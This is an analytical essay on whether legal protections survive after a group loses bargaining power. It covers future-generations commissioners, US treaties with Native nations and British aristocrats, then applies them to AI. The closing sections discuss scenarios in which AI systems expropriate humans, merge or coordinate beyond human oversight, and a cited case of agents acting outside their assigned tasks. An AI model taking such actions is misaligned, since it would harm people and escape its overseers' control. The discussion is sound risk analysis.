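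Individual members of parliament had proposed Hungary's office without success since 2001. It did not come from government policy, according to slides from the OECD. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009* (2009) recounts that parliament created the office by an almost unanimous vote, after talks among the parties and strong support from President László Sólyom. The commissioner could tell polluters to stop breaking the law and, if they did not, ask a court to make them stop and repair the damage.

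Viktor Orbán's new constitution for Hungary, which took effect in 2012, obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources "for future generations". But the law that accompanied it dissolved the independent office that represented future generations, and the deputy commissioner who replaced it lacked its strongest power, which was to act against polluting companies. Converge, a research project, put the deputy's reduced staff at four. The first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, resigned in 2012 over the changes, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, an account by the ombudsman's own office (AJBH). Krajnyák reports that the deputies have since gained staff and independence.

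### The Welsh commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies in Wales to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals. A body may reject a recommendation from the Future Generations Commissioner, but it must explain why and say what it will do instead, as latham.london's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 and the public trust doctrine* (2017) notes.

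Campaigners against a school closure tried to enforce Wales's Future Generations Act in court and lost. According to the BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, the judge called the act's central duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The judge also ruled that judicial review was the wrong way to enforce it. The Auditor General for Wales has said the act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended", according to the Morning Star's *Watchdog slams failure of future generations Act*. Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?*, acknowledge the act's difficulties but defend it against the charge that it is merely aspirational.

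The commissioner, Derek Walker, credits the act with helping to stop a motorway across protected wetlands near Newport. The first minister cancelled it in 2019, although a public inquiry had supported it and the government had already spent more than £100 million (Emily Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). But the estimated cost had grown to over £1.6 billion, so the decision also spared living taxpayers a large bill. The act has been less effective when money is short. Nation.Cymru's *Wales risks 'long-term damage' to cultural opportunities without new law* reports Walker's complaint that public funding for culture has fallen by 17 percent since the act passed, although a thriving culture is one of the act's seven goals.

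The evidence is mixed on whether offices for future generations survive only if they are weak. The Israeli case supports this, since members of parliament said they resented the commission's authority. Hungary is less clear, because the reform that made its commissioner for future generations a deputy did the same to the separate commissioner for national minorities, as part of Orbán's wider overhaul. The Welsh office has survived the 2026 change of ruling party from Labour to Plaid Cymru, but the new government has adopted some of Commissioner Walker's recommendations, so it has had little reason to remove him.

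### Living claimants and the climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign begun by law students from Pacific islands. The court unanimously held that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches it may have to stop the conduct and pay compensation. The court used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' obligations, but did not treat it as a separate source of obligations.

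The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change is not binding, and only states can bring cases before the court. An unborn Pacific islander therefore depends on a government that chooses to sue. Vanuatu, which led the request for the opinion, has a reason to sue because rising seas and stronger storms already threaten its people. Krajnyák finds a similar pattern in national courts, which tend to accept climate claims when the plaintiffs include children or young people. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled for young plaintiffs who objected that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Future generations benefit from such cases as far as they share the interests of people already alive, and they are less likely to share them when the harm begins a century from now.

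### Price and identification

Protection may be strongest where it requires little sacrifice and where the protectors identify with the protected, which would explain these differences. South Korea's ban on dog meat fits this hypothesis well. In January 2024 its parliament voted 208 to 0 to outlaw breeding and killing dogs for food from 2027. Few South Koreans still ate dog, and millions kept one as a pet. The law did not protect pigs, which South Koreans eat in large numbers.

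Neither low cost nor identification with a vulnerable group is enough by itself to protect that group. Boys who swept chimneys waited decades for protection, although brushes could have replaced them. Most people care more about their grandchildren than about almost anyone else, but the measures that would help their grandchildren most, such as cutting emissions quickly, are expensive now and bring much of their benefit later.

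Some protection lasts even though it is expensive. Rich countries spend about 5 percent of national income on education, much of it on compulsory schooling. Childless taxpayers help to pay, and have a reason to accept this because today's pupils will support them in old age. Cows and pigs also provide for people, but farmers can profit from them without treating them well.

Identification is also hard to measure. If the only evidence that people identify with an animal is that they protect it, identification can't explain the protection. Pet ownership is separate evidence that people identify with dogs, but whales inspire strong feelings even in people who have never seen one.

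Britain's ban on sow stalls fits the hypothesis badly. The government decided in 1991 to outlaw them from 1999, years before the European Union restricted them, and British farmers had to pay for new buildings. Most Britons had no more contact with sows than Americans did. The national breeding herd shrank by more than a third over the following decade, though a strong pound and outbreaks of disease contributed. Parliament kept the ban, but imported pork from farms that used the stalls remained legal, and many shoppers bought it.

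## Protection after bargaining power is lost: Native American nations and the British aristocracy

Unlike children and animals, Native American nations and the British aristocracy once had bargaining power, and they obtained legal protection while others still had reason to fear or court them. Both later came to matter little to the people who governed. Native nations lost most of their land within a few generations, while British aristocrats lost political control but kept legal title to much of their property.

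### Playing empires against one another

For more than a century, Native nations in eastern North America could choose among rival empires. In the summer of 1701 the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) made peace with the French at Montreal and renewed their ties with the English at Albany, and both empires courted them for decades. The Creek leader Alexander McGillivray accepted Spanish protection in 1784 and signed a treaty with the United States in 1790. The Americans secretly gave him a salary, and Spain responded by raising the pension it already paid him.

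After independence, some Americans thought they could do without this kind of diplomacy. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* quotes James Duane, a member of the Continental Congress, who in 1784 wanted officials to stop using even the word "nation" for the Haudenosaunee. But the country was broke and had no standing army, and Native nations could get guns from the British, who were still along the Canadian border, and from the Spanish in Louisiana. George Washington concluded that buying land was cheaper than fighting for it. His secretary of war, Henry Knox, agreed, and also believed that the nations had a right to the soil as its first occupants. In 1787 Congress promised the nations "the utmost good faith" and said it would not take their land without consent, except in "just and lawful wars".

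Washington and Knox expected Native nations to disappear as settlement spread, so promising them permanent payments did not look expensive. Cracow's protectors likewise declared an arrangement permanent, though they thought it would be temporary.

The nations' choices narrowed as France, and later Spain, gave up territory. In 1810 the Shawnee leader Tecumseh warned that he would ally with Britain unless the United States gave up land it had bought the year before. He fought beside the British in the War of 1812 and died in battle in 1813. At the peace talks in Ghent, Britain first demanded a Native buffer state between the United States and Canada, but settled for Article IX. In that article, as given in Infoplease's *Treaty of Ghent*, the United States promised to make peace with any tribes it was still fighting and "forthwith to restore" what they had possessed in 1811. The United States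 largely ignored this promise, according to the National Park Service's *War's End*, and Britain showed little interest in enforcing it.

The Creeks had a strong reason to invoke Article IX, because Andrew Jackson had made them cede more than 20 million acres in August 1814. The United States answered that its war with them had ended before the Treaty of Ghent, so the article did not cover them. A British officer in Florida took up their case, but London did not support him. Britain was now in South's position in the example of Middle, and it had lost interest. After Spain agreed in 1819 to give up Florida, the south-eastern nations had no rival empire nearby to turn to.

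### Measuring how harsh the treaties became

Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, summarizes his study of how treaty terms changed. He collected about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used a computer to score their similarity by the short strings of characters they shared. A scaling technique then arranged the documents along a line, and Spirling used well-known treaties to interpret their positions. The original article, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), reports that the line captured how "harsh" the terms were in the land and resources they took, and that the treaties' wording supported this interpretation.

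Spirling found that terms hardly changed after 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with Native nations. The United States had begun to drive harder bargains in the 1820s, as it grew more powerful and Native nations weakened. Plains Humanities, a reference site on the Great Plains, gives a similar date, saying that the balance of population swung toward the settlers after 1812 and that Native nations, poor and under pressure, rarely had any option but to sell land.

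The timing fits the loss of foreign allies, but the settler population was also growing fast, and the study doesn't separate the two. Spirling concludes that specific institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power. This goes somewhat beyond his evidence, since the reform of 1871 only changed who negotiated for the United States. It doesn't show whether a very different institution, such as a court that could make the government keep its promises, would have made a difference.

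The study also measures the terms written in the documents, which could be much better than the actual outcomes. In 1851 more than a hundred Native nations in California signed eighteen treaties, agreeing to give up about 66 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret. The nations lost the land they had expected to keep and received nothing for the rest.

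### Rights on paper

In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which cleared the House of Representatives by 102 votes to 97. The act allowed the president to offer eastern nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. Moving was officially voluntary, but Georgia had extended its laws over Cherokee territory, and in 1831 it imprisoned a missionary, Samuel Worcester, for living there without a state licence.

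In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia nonetheless kept Worcester in prison until the following year and distributed Cherokee land to white Georgians by lottery. Jackson, by now president, continued to press for removal. In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty that gave up the nation's eastern land, and the Senate approved it with one vote to spare. The army forced about 16,000 Cherokees west in 1838, and by common estimates about 4,000 died.

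The close votes show that removal had many opponents. But a voter in Georgia could win a farm through removal, much as the bystanders in Weingast's model get a share of what the ruler takes.

The end of treaty-making in 1871 did not cancel the existing treaties. American Indian magazine's *1871* notes that Congress agreed to honour about 368 that the United States had ratified since 1778. But Congress could still override them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). An 1867 treaty had promised the Kiowa and Comanche that they would lose no more of their reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. Without enough valid signatures, Congress opened about two million acres to settlers, and the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. The court ruled against him and held that judges must presume Congress had acted in good faith.

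American law lets Congress override treaties with foreign states too, but those states may be able to retaliate, which the Kiowa could no longer do by 1903. Under a policy begun in 1887, the government was also dividing reservations into individual plots and selling much of the remaining land. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

### What the breaches cost the United States

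Breaking treaties was dangerous at first. When the government failed to keep settlers off land it had guaranteed, the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and others formed an alliance, and by 1786 they had warned Congress that they would defend themselves. That June, Congress had to borrow $16 to pay a Native delegation. In August it required Americans who wanted to live among the nations to get a licence. In 1791 an alliance of north-western nations killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle.

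Later breaches also led to wars, but none that threatened the survival of the United States. In 1868 the government promised the Black Hills of Dakota to the Lakota, then failed to keep gold miners out. Lakota and Cheyenne fighters killed about 260 soldiers at the Little Bighorn in 1876, and the government took the hills the next year.

If a reputation for breaking promises had hurt the United States, it should have had to offer later signatories better terms. Spirling found that the terms it offered them were harsher. That doesn't prove its reputation had no effect, because the United States might have obtained even more land if the nations had trusted it. But distrust does little to help a party that has to sign anyway. European governments were clearly separate from the Native nations, and they kept making treaties with the United States.

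Most of the financial compensation came after 1946, when Congress created a commission to hear old claims. The commission awarded about $818 million before it closed in 1978. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million for the Black Hills. The Sioux, who include the Lakota, have refused the money because they want the land. A government deciding in 1877 whether to break a promise had little reason to worry about a court judgment a century later.

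### How courts took up the old treaties again

Treaties with Native nations remained law even when nobody enforced them, according to *Treaties and Treaty Making*. Judges read the words as the Native signatories would have understood them and resolve doubts in favour of the Native nations, a method that *Indian Canon Originalism* traces to the Supreme Court in 1832. They also expect Congress to say so clearly when it ends a treaty right. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the Menominee of Wisconsin could still hunt and fish under an 1854 treaty because the law that ended federal supervision of the tribe had not mentioned those rights.

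A dormant treaty can also be enforced only if a claimant survives, a court will hear the claim and a government will obey the court. The Cherokees won a favourable judgment in 1832 but had no government willing to obey it. Treaties of 1854 and 1855 let Native tribes in what is now the state of Washington go on fishing at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. The talks were held in a trade jargon of a few hundred words, so the signatories could hardly have agreed to fine legal distinctions. By 1970 the tribes were catching 5 percent or less of the salmon and the state had been arresting their fishermen, but the federal government was now willing to sue the state on their behalf. In 1974 the federal judge George Boldt ruled that the tribes were entitled to up to half of the fish that could safely be caught. State officials resisted, and the federal court had to supervise the fishery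 for a time. The Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling in 1979.

*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) revived much larger claims. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that Congress had never abolished the reservation it promised the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in the 1830s. Federal law therefore barred Oklahoma from prosecuting Native defendants for major crimes committed on the reservation. Oklahoma's courts applied the same reasoning to other reservations, which brought the total reservation land to about 43 percent of the state, according to The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Has Another Tribal Sovereignty Test on Its Hands*.

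Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, attacks the decision in *Nearly Imposed Anarchy on Oklahoma* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026). He quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who objected in dissent that the ruling upset an understanding more than a century old. The same difficulty arises in reviving any norm that people have long ignored, because they form expectations based on the breach. The majority answered that only Congress could abolish the reservation, however long Oklahoma had disregarded it.

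Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had joined the *McGirt* majority, died two months after the ruling, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her. In 2022, the court ruled five to four in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* that the state could also prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Within two years, the court had widened and then narrowed a protection that had gone unused for a century, partly because one justice had been replaced.

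By late 2026, the courts had not settled how far *McGirt* extends. Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who works for her nation and lives within its reservation, had claimed she was exempt from state income tax. Oklahoma's supreme court ruled against her in 2025, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in April 2026. Stitt said this left "no doubt" that *McGirt* applies only to major crimes (KJRH's *TAX RULING UPHELD*). But the Court sets no national precedent when it declines a case. Law360's *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says* reports that a judge has let several nations continue their challenge to state hunting and fishing licences on reservation land.

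On 17 November 2026 a federal appeals court heard two more cases, one on the status of the Osage reservation and one on the Muscogee Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*). The Osage want the court to reopen its own 2010 ruling that their reservation no longer exists. KJRH's *Osage Nation challenges 2010 reservation ruling in federal appeals court* says the judges announced no decision that day. In the Muscogee case, Tulsa's district attorney wants to prosecute Native people from other tribes for minor crimes within the reservation. The judges seemed more receptive to the Muscogee side, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *U.S. appeals court questions Tulsa DA over non-Muscogee jurisdiction* (2026). The Muscogee Nation's lawyer told them that most local governments within the reservation already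 cooperate with the nation.

The revival came too late for people who had died during removal, and it restored much less than the treaties had promised. Dams and logging had damaged the salmon runs before Boldt divided the catch. *McGirt* changed who may prosecute certain crimes but did not return privately owned land to the Muscogee. These limits probably made both rulings easier for other Americans to accept. Under *Lone Wolf*, Congress could still abolish the reservation by passing a law.

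The revival also reflects Native Americans' own influence, not only restraint by the powerful. Native Americans have been citizens since 1924, and some nations are now large employers. Stitt complains that tribes spend millions on election campaigns and are the largest advertisers in Oklahoma's media. Treaty rights helped them regain some of this influence, and it now helps to protect those rights.

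### How British landowners lost control

Some writers on AI hope humans could keep their property after losing control, as British landowners did. In the 1870s fewer than 5,000 people owned more than half of England and Wales, and landowners filled most seats in the House of Commons until about 1885. Parliament gave many more men the vote in 1867 and 1884. In 1909 the House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats, rejected a budget that would have taxed land. The Lords gave up their veto over most bills in 1911, after the government won two elections and threatened to have the king create hundreds of new peers.

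Landowners' incomes had already fallen, as cheap American grain helped push English farm rents down by about a quarter between the late 1870s and the mid-1890s. The top rate of tax on estates at death rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. Many families sold land after the First World War. By one famous estimate, a quarter of England changed hands in about four years, though later historians think the share was much smaller.

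*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) reappraises the older view that falling land values, lavish spending and disdain for commerce ruined the aristocracy. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) use official records of what hereditary peers left when they died to show that peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War and was not linked to the price of farmland. Their average wealth fell from more than £20 million in today's money to about £5 million, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*.

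Recorded estates were smaller when death duties were higher, but Bond and Morton think tax avoidance explains much of this. A peer who gave his land to his son or put it in a trust years before he died could leave little on paper while the family stayed rich. Parliament also softened the tax by giving farmland a lower rate from 1925 and exempting much of it from 1992, though it has taxed the largest farming estates again since April 2026.

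### Why Parliament did not seize the estates

By 1945 a British government could have taken the great estates without paying for them. Labour had a large majority, and the House of Lords could only delay its bills. Yet Parliament usually paid for the aristocratic property it took. In 1938, for example, it nationalized the right to charge royalties on coal, which had made several noble families very rich, and set aside about £66 million in compensation.

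A duke held his farmland under much the same law as a shopkeeper held his shop. If Parliament could seize the duke's land without payment, shopkeepers had reason to worry about their own property. Georgia's land lottery did not threaten white farmers in this way, because none of them held their land by an Indian treaty. High death duties were a partial exception to the protection of aristocratic property, but they applied to all large fortunes, and rich people without titles helped resist them.

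Aristocrats also had personal ties to the people who replaced them. They married the daughters of bankers and American millionaires, and successful industrialists bought estates and received titles. David Lloyd George, who proposed the land taxes of 1909 as chancellor, became an earl in 1945. Clement Attlee, whose government raised death duties to 80 percent, became one in 1955.

The Cherokees had ties to white society too. Their principal chief, John Ross, had mostly Scottish ancestors, and the nation had a written constitution, a newspaper and some wealthy planters who owned slaves. None of this prevented their removal. Family ties and shared customs offer little protection when the law can still separate a group from everyone else.

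Holding land as individuals did not make Native people safe either, because ordinary property law protects a minority only if the courts apply it equally. In early twentieth-century Oklahoma, county courts appointed white guardians to manage the property of many Native landowners, and some guardians sold it or stole the income.

Irish landlords are an intermediate case. Most were Protestants in a mainly Catholic country, so religion set them apart from their tenants, which was rare in England. From 1903 the British government offered them generous terms to sell, lending tenants the money to buy and adding a 12 percent bonus. After most of Ireland became independent in 1922, its new government forced the remaining landlords to sell but paid them in bonds. By then arsonists had burned more than 200 of their country houses. Landlords thus kept some legal protection despite this religious divide,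 although Britain's wish for peace in Ireland explains much of its generosity.

Aristocrats elsewhere fared much worse. The Bolsheviks took Russian nobles' land without compensation in 1917, and the authorities in Soviet-occupied Germany did the same in 1945 to anyone with more than 100 hectares. In those countries, revolution or occupation had also overthrown the legal order that protected other people's property. British landowners lost power gradually, under laws that their successors also relied on, and had time to sell land and buy shares. Native nations lost their bargaining power faster, to settlers who wanted the land itself. These differences might explain as much of British landowners' better treatment as shared law or kinship does.

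British peers were less successful in keeping privileges that nobody else shared. In 1999 Parliament removed 667 people who had inherited seats in the Lords and let another 92 stay (*House of Lords Act 1999*). The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended that exception on 29 April 2026. The government had to compromise to pass the law, and The Week's *Britain ousts hereditary peers from House of Lords* reports that about 15 Conservatives were to keep their seats as life peers, whose heirs do not inherit them. The minister Nick Thomas-Symonds called inherited seats "an archaic and undemocratic principle" (Los Angeles Times, *Lords a-leaving*, 2026).

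The law took no land from anyone. Peers shared the protection of property with millions of other voters, and that protection outlasted their veto and their seats. But the seats also gave peers power over everyone else, so democrats had a reason to abolish them that did not apply to the estates. And since other owners still had an interest in secure property, the survival of the estates doesn't show that the norm could have protected the aristocracy without that interest.

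## Whether AI systems would keep protections for humans

British landowners kept much of their property after losing control of Parliament because millions of other owners relied on the same law. Some writers on AI hope that shared law could protect humans in the same way. They imagine a future in which many AI systems together run the economy, the armed forces and the courts. None of these systems needs human workers or soldiers, and human support would not help one of them win a dispute with another. But they have inherited laws from a time when those in power did need people, and those laws give humans property rights and a right to live.

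The world of late 2026 is far from this, since AI systems cannot legally own property and people still set most of their tasks. But *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that were meant to run in isolation but found a shared channel, developed their own conventions within hours and settled within days on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

If humans in that future still own things worth taking, the case meets the conditions for a test of persistence.

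### The argument from shared law

In "Prefer Law to Values", an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the law robots follow matters more than how weak they are or what they value. When he asked his students in 2009 what robots they would like in future, most wanted weak ones that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop he attended around the same time cared more about giving robots the right values. Hanson compares humans, once machines far surpass them, to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell and don't need the inhabitants to share their opinions. They mainly need low prices, some people they like and protection from thieves. If the machines "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans, Hanson expects human savings to buy a comfortable retirement.

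Hanson doesn't explain why the machines would use one law for both. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, offers a reason. Guive Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that every other owner would then fear being next, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing. His argument about AI has four premises:

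- There are many AI systems, and no single one can do without the rest.
- They need property rules to deal with one another.
- The rules they inherit also protect human owners.
- Seizing human property would make AI systems fear for their own.

Assadi therefore wants AI systems to have property rights, including a right to wages, once they have goals that persist from one task to the next. The systems would then have something to lose if the rules collapsed. Companies would also have a commercial reason to build systems that choose to hand over part of their wages.

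Assadi's historical evidence is the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property after 1917. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy was not the only cause. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took property from the farmers and factory owners who produced the output. Humans in Assadi's future produce nothing, so taking their property would not directly reduce output.

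Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. As Assadi points out, they assume that AI systems will still want to buy human labour, for example to maintain data centres. Their argument therefore covers an earlier period, when trade gives AI systems an ordinary interest in leaving humans alone, and doesn't show that the protection would outlast the trade. Assadi wants his argument to hold even when humans live entirely off what they own. But it also depends on the earlier period, because he expects AI systems to join the human property system while their skills are uneven and they still need human partners. He thinks they will be stuck with that system once human labour is obsolete.

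### One system, or several that act as one

Assadi considers three arrangements that might replace the inherited rules as a focal point. Property rights might belong only to a single dominant system, only to systems with superhuman skill at coordinating, or to all AI systems but no humans.

A single dominant system would have no use for property rules, because it would have no equals to make them with. Early writers on AI risk often expected such a system to emerge, since a program that could improve its own software might outpace every rival. Assadi examines this possibility with a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI systems do the research, better software means more research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last, and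 if *r* is below 1, each takes more.

Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. He expects slower progress when the supply of chips is fixed and AI systems have to produce all their own data, so he gives a runaway improvement in software a 5 to 10 percent chance. He accepts that property rights would offer little protection against a lone system that could do everything itself.

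In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their online supplement *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* responds to the argument from shared law. They think it is hard to predict whether one system or many will emerge. Even if there are many at first, they might jointly build a single successor to pursue a mixture of their goals, or find a way to merge. The number of systems at the start would then matter much less than whether they stayed separate.

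If AI systems stay separate, they will need some rules, but not necessarily the ones they inherit. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers have had very little private property. A good hunter who refused to share his kill faced ridicule, then exclusion, and sometimes murder. Assadi uses this to show that property depends more on coordination than on human instinct, so AI systems could respect it without human feelings. But the example also shows that a group can coordinate on a very different rule.

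AI systems that coordinate better than humans are a more serious threat to the argument, because they might find another way to solve the problems that property rules exist to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems could inspect one another's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves to make this easier. Two systems could also oversee the building of a third that both trust. Humans could not join such arrangements, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

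Assadi doubts that coordination will become so easy. Rational parties often fail to agree because each has private information, or because neither can bind its future self. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so sharing them would not automatically prove good faith, and a jointly built enforcer might contain a flaw that one party had hidden. He also points out that Amazon does not seize the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better organized than he is. The comparison leaves out the government, which is stronger than both and answers to voters, including the ice cream seller, whereas in the case at issue the AI systems are the government.

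Mutual inspection would also undermine the fear of being next. When humans see someone break a promise to a third party, they worry because they have to guess how he will treat them. An AI system that could read another's intentions directly would not need to guess. It might find that the other was willing to rob humans but not AI systems, and keep trading with it.

### Eggs, mice and the animals people eat

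Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems would reach the same conclusion even without reading minds. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen decides he is a thief and refuses to trade with him. The farmer and his neighbours all respect property, but none of them thinks the hen owns anything. AI systems could likewise divide the world among themselves without agreeing that most of it belongs to humans.

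Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a city whose founding law gives most of the property to mice. Officials must obey the choices the mice make by running over a board marked with options. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power. The example shows that a law can't protect its beneficiaries if nobody with power has a reason to apply it. It is less clear that humans under AI would be as helpless as mice, which can't complain when the law is broken or even understand that they own anything.

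Assadi borrows a point from the researcher Katja Grace. He says people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't explain an offer to them. If ants understood wages, people could hire them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can already make and keep contracts, so he expects them to keep taking part in commerce at whatever level they can understand.

In the AXRP interview, Filan replies that AI systems may develop forms of cooperation as far beyond humans as joint-stock companies are beyond ants. He adds that animals seem to understand the wish not to be killed, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answers that animals do not follow such a rule themselves. But his own argument depends on whether the strong fear setting a precedent that a still stronger party could later use against them, not on whether the weak reciprocate. That fear could lead people to spare pigs now so that AI systems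 will later spare humans, but hardly anyone spares pigs for this reason.

Assadi thinks most people have never considered the idea, whereas AI systems will know from the start that better ones may replace them. He wonders whether he should become a vegetarian again. Filan's impression is that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. This is only an impression, and few people believe their diet will influence future AI, but it suggests that knowing about possible successors may not be enough to make people give something up to set a good precedent.

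Assadi responds to the third arrangement, in which only AI systems hold property, by arguing that a natural dividing line doesn't usually lead to war. AI systems will differ from one another, many will work in organizations alongside humans, and their quarrels might divide them in other ways. He thinks denying them rights is the surest way to unite them against humans, and notes that slave revolts have sometimes ended in massacres of free people. This is a reasonable argument against provoking AI systems, but it gives those that already have rights less reason to leave human property alone.

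The nearest historical case Assadi can find to a rational seizure of everything another group owned is the British colonization of Tasmania. He stresses that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two sides had never shared a legal system. But the Cherokees had treaties, a written constitution and a favourable judgment from the US Supreme Court, and they still lost their land. Assadi blames Andrew Jackson's prejudice and the government's weak control over settlers, and says that removal made other Native nations harder to deal with. Spirling's finding that later treaties were harsher suggests that their distrust did the United States little harm.

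### Who would be next

The strongest part of the AXRP exchange is about whether useful AI systems could safely exclude useless humans from protection. Assadi imagines three grades of system, A, B and C, with C the most capable. If the B and C systems seize human property, the A systems will notice that the weakest owners have lost everything and that the A systems are now the weakest.

Filan replies that A still does useful work, so a rule could protect only owners who produce something and A would still be safe. Assadi answers that A will one day be obsolete too, but will still own what it saved. A rule that lets owners lose their property once they are no longer useful is bad for anyone who expects to stop working. The same should apply to B and even to C, as long as progress continues.

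Assadi also considers whether engineers could keep upgrading old AI systems so that they never became obsolete. Such systems would have no reason to identify with retired humans, but he asks why engineers could not keep upgrading humans as well. Filan thinks upgrading humans would be harder, because engineers can design AI systems to be easy to modify and the brain did not evolve to be. Progress might also end, and the best systems would then have no successors to replace them.

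Assadi has a different argument for the case where the top systems will never be obsolete. Suppose they do 60 percent of the work and weaker systems do the other 40 percent. If the top systems expropriate humans, the weaker ones may strike or demand higher pay, and the losses from the disruption could exceed the value of the property taken. Filan points out that the top systems could also seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them. Human conquerors cannot copy themselves, so AI systems may find conquest more tempting. Assadi replies that computers are easier to wreck than land, and that an economy may always need small, cheap systems for routine work.

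These replies make it plausible that many AI systems would fear being next, but only while they see humans as the first in a series of obsolete owners. If they see humans as a separate kind of thing, like the hen, they can't infer anything about their own future from human losses.

### The sum each system would do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI system would gain 10 from dividing up human property and lose 100 if the property rules collapsed. If taking the property raises the chance of collapse by *p*, its expected value to each system is 10 − 100*p*. The systems do better by leaving the property alone only if *p* is above 10 percentage points.

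| What AI systems infer from the seizure | Added chance of collapse | Expected loss | Net value of seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any owner may be next | 30% | 30 | −20 |
| Any owner who produces nothing may be next | 12% | 12 | −2 |
| Only humans may lose their property | 2% | 2 | +8 |

The gain and the value of the property system are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how cleanly humans can be separated from AI systems, and a clean separation turns dropping property rights for humans from a net loss into a net gain for the AI systems. The threshold model gave a similar result for attacks on outsiders. Assadi therefore has to show that AI systems could not keep property for themselves and drop it for humans. Showing that they would suffer badly without property isn't enough.

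The result also depends on how the proceeds are divided. If one of 50 systems takes everything, it gains 500, which is more than the loss of 100 even if collapse is certain. The other 49 gain nothing and still face the risk, so they have a reason to stop it. A seizure that gives every system a share is harder to prevent because, like the abuses in Weingast's model, it wins over those who might have resisted.

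Filan worries about a chain reaction in which one AI system's successful seizure gives the others less reason to hold back. If each of 200 systems independently had a 0.5 percent chance of trying to seize something, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 percent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and hopes that AI systems would police one another. They would have little reason to do so, however, if they did not regard the seizure as theft.

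In the interview, Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He doesn't derive these figures from a model. Most of the risk he has in mind comes from one system, or a closely coordinated group, rapidly outgrowing everyone else.

### Owning property without controlling much

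Humans could also lose out even if AI systems seized nothing. Suppose humans own the whole economy at first, but each year 2 percent of their share passes to AI systems through wages, fees and new industries that humans failed to invest in. Humans would own about 36 percent after 50 years and 13 percent after a century. If the economy had grown a hundredfold by then, they would still be about 13 times as rich as at the start. But they would own a small part of businesses that they did not run and probably could not understand. Shareholders already find it hard to supervise managers who know more than they do.

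The computer scientist David Duvenaud compares this to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he also mentions kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads. These are better examples of losing control than of losing property, because peers' recorded wealth held up until the First World War and some royal families are still rich.

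A shrinking human share might even make seizure less likely. If human property were worth only 1 to each AI system instead of 10, an added risk of collapse above 1 percent would deter them, and seizure would not be worthwhile even on the clean line in the table. Duvenaud expects things to go fairly well for humans for a while, with cheap goods and good services. The danger comes later, when a growing machine economy runs short of land or energy. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre that could instead support millions of digital minds. The machines, or the government, might come to see the family's way of life as criminally wasteful. In the calculation, the gain from seizure would then rise again, at a time when humans had even less influence.

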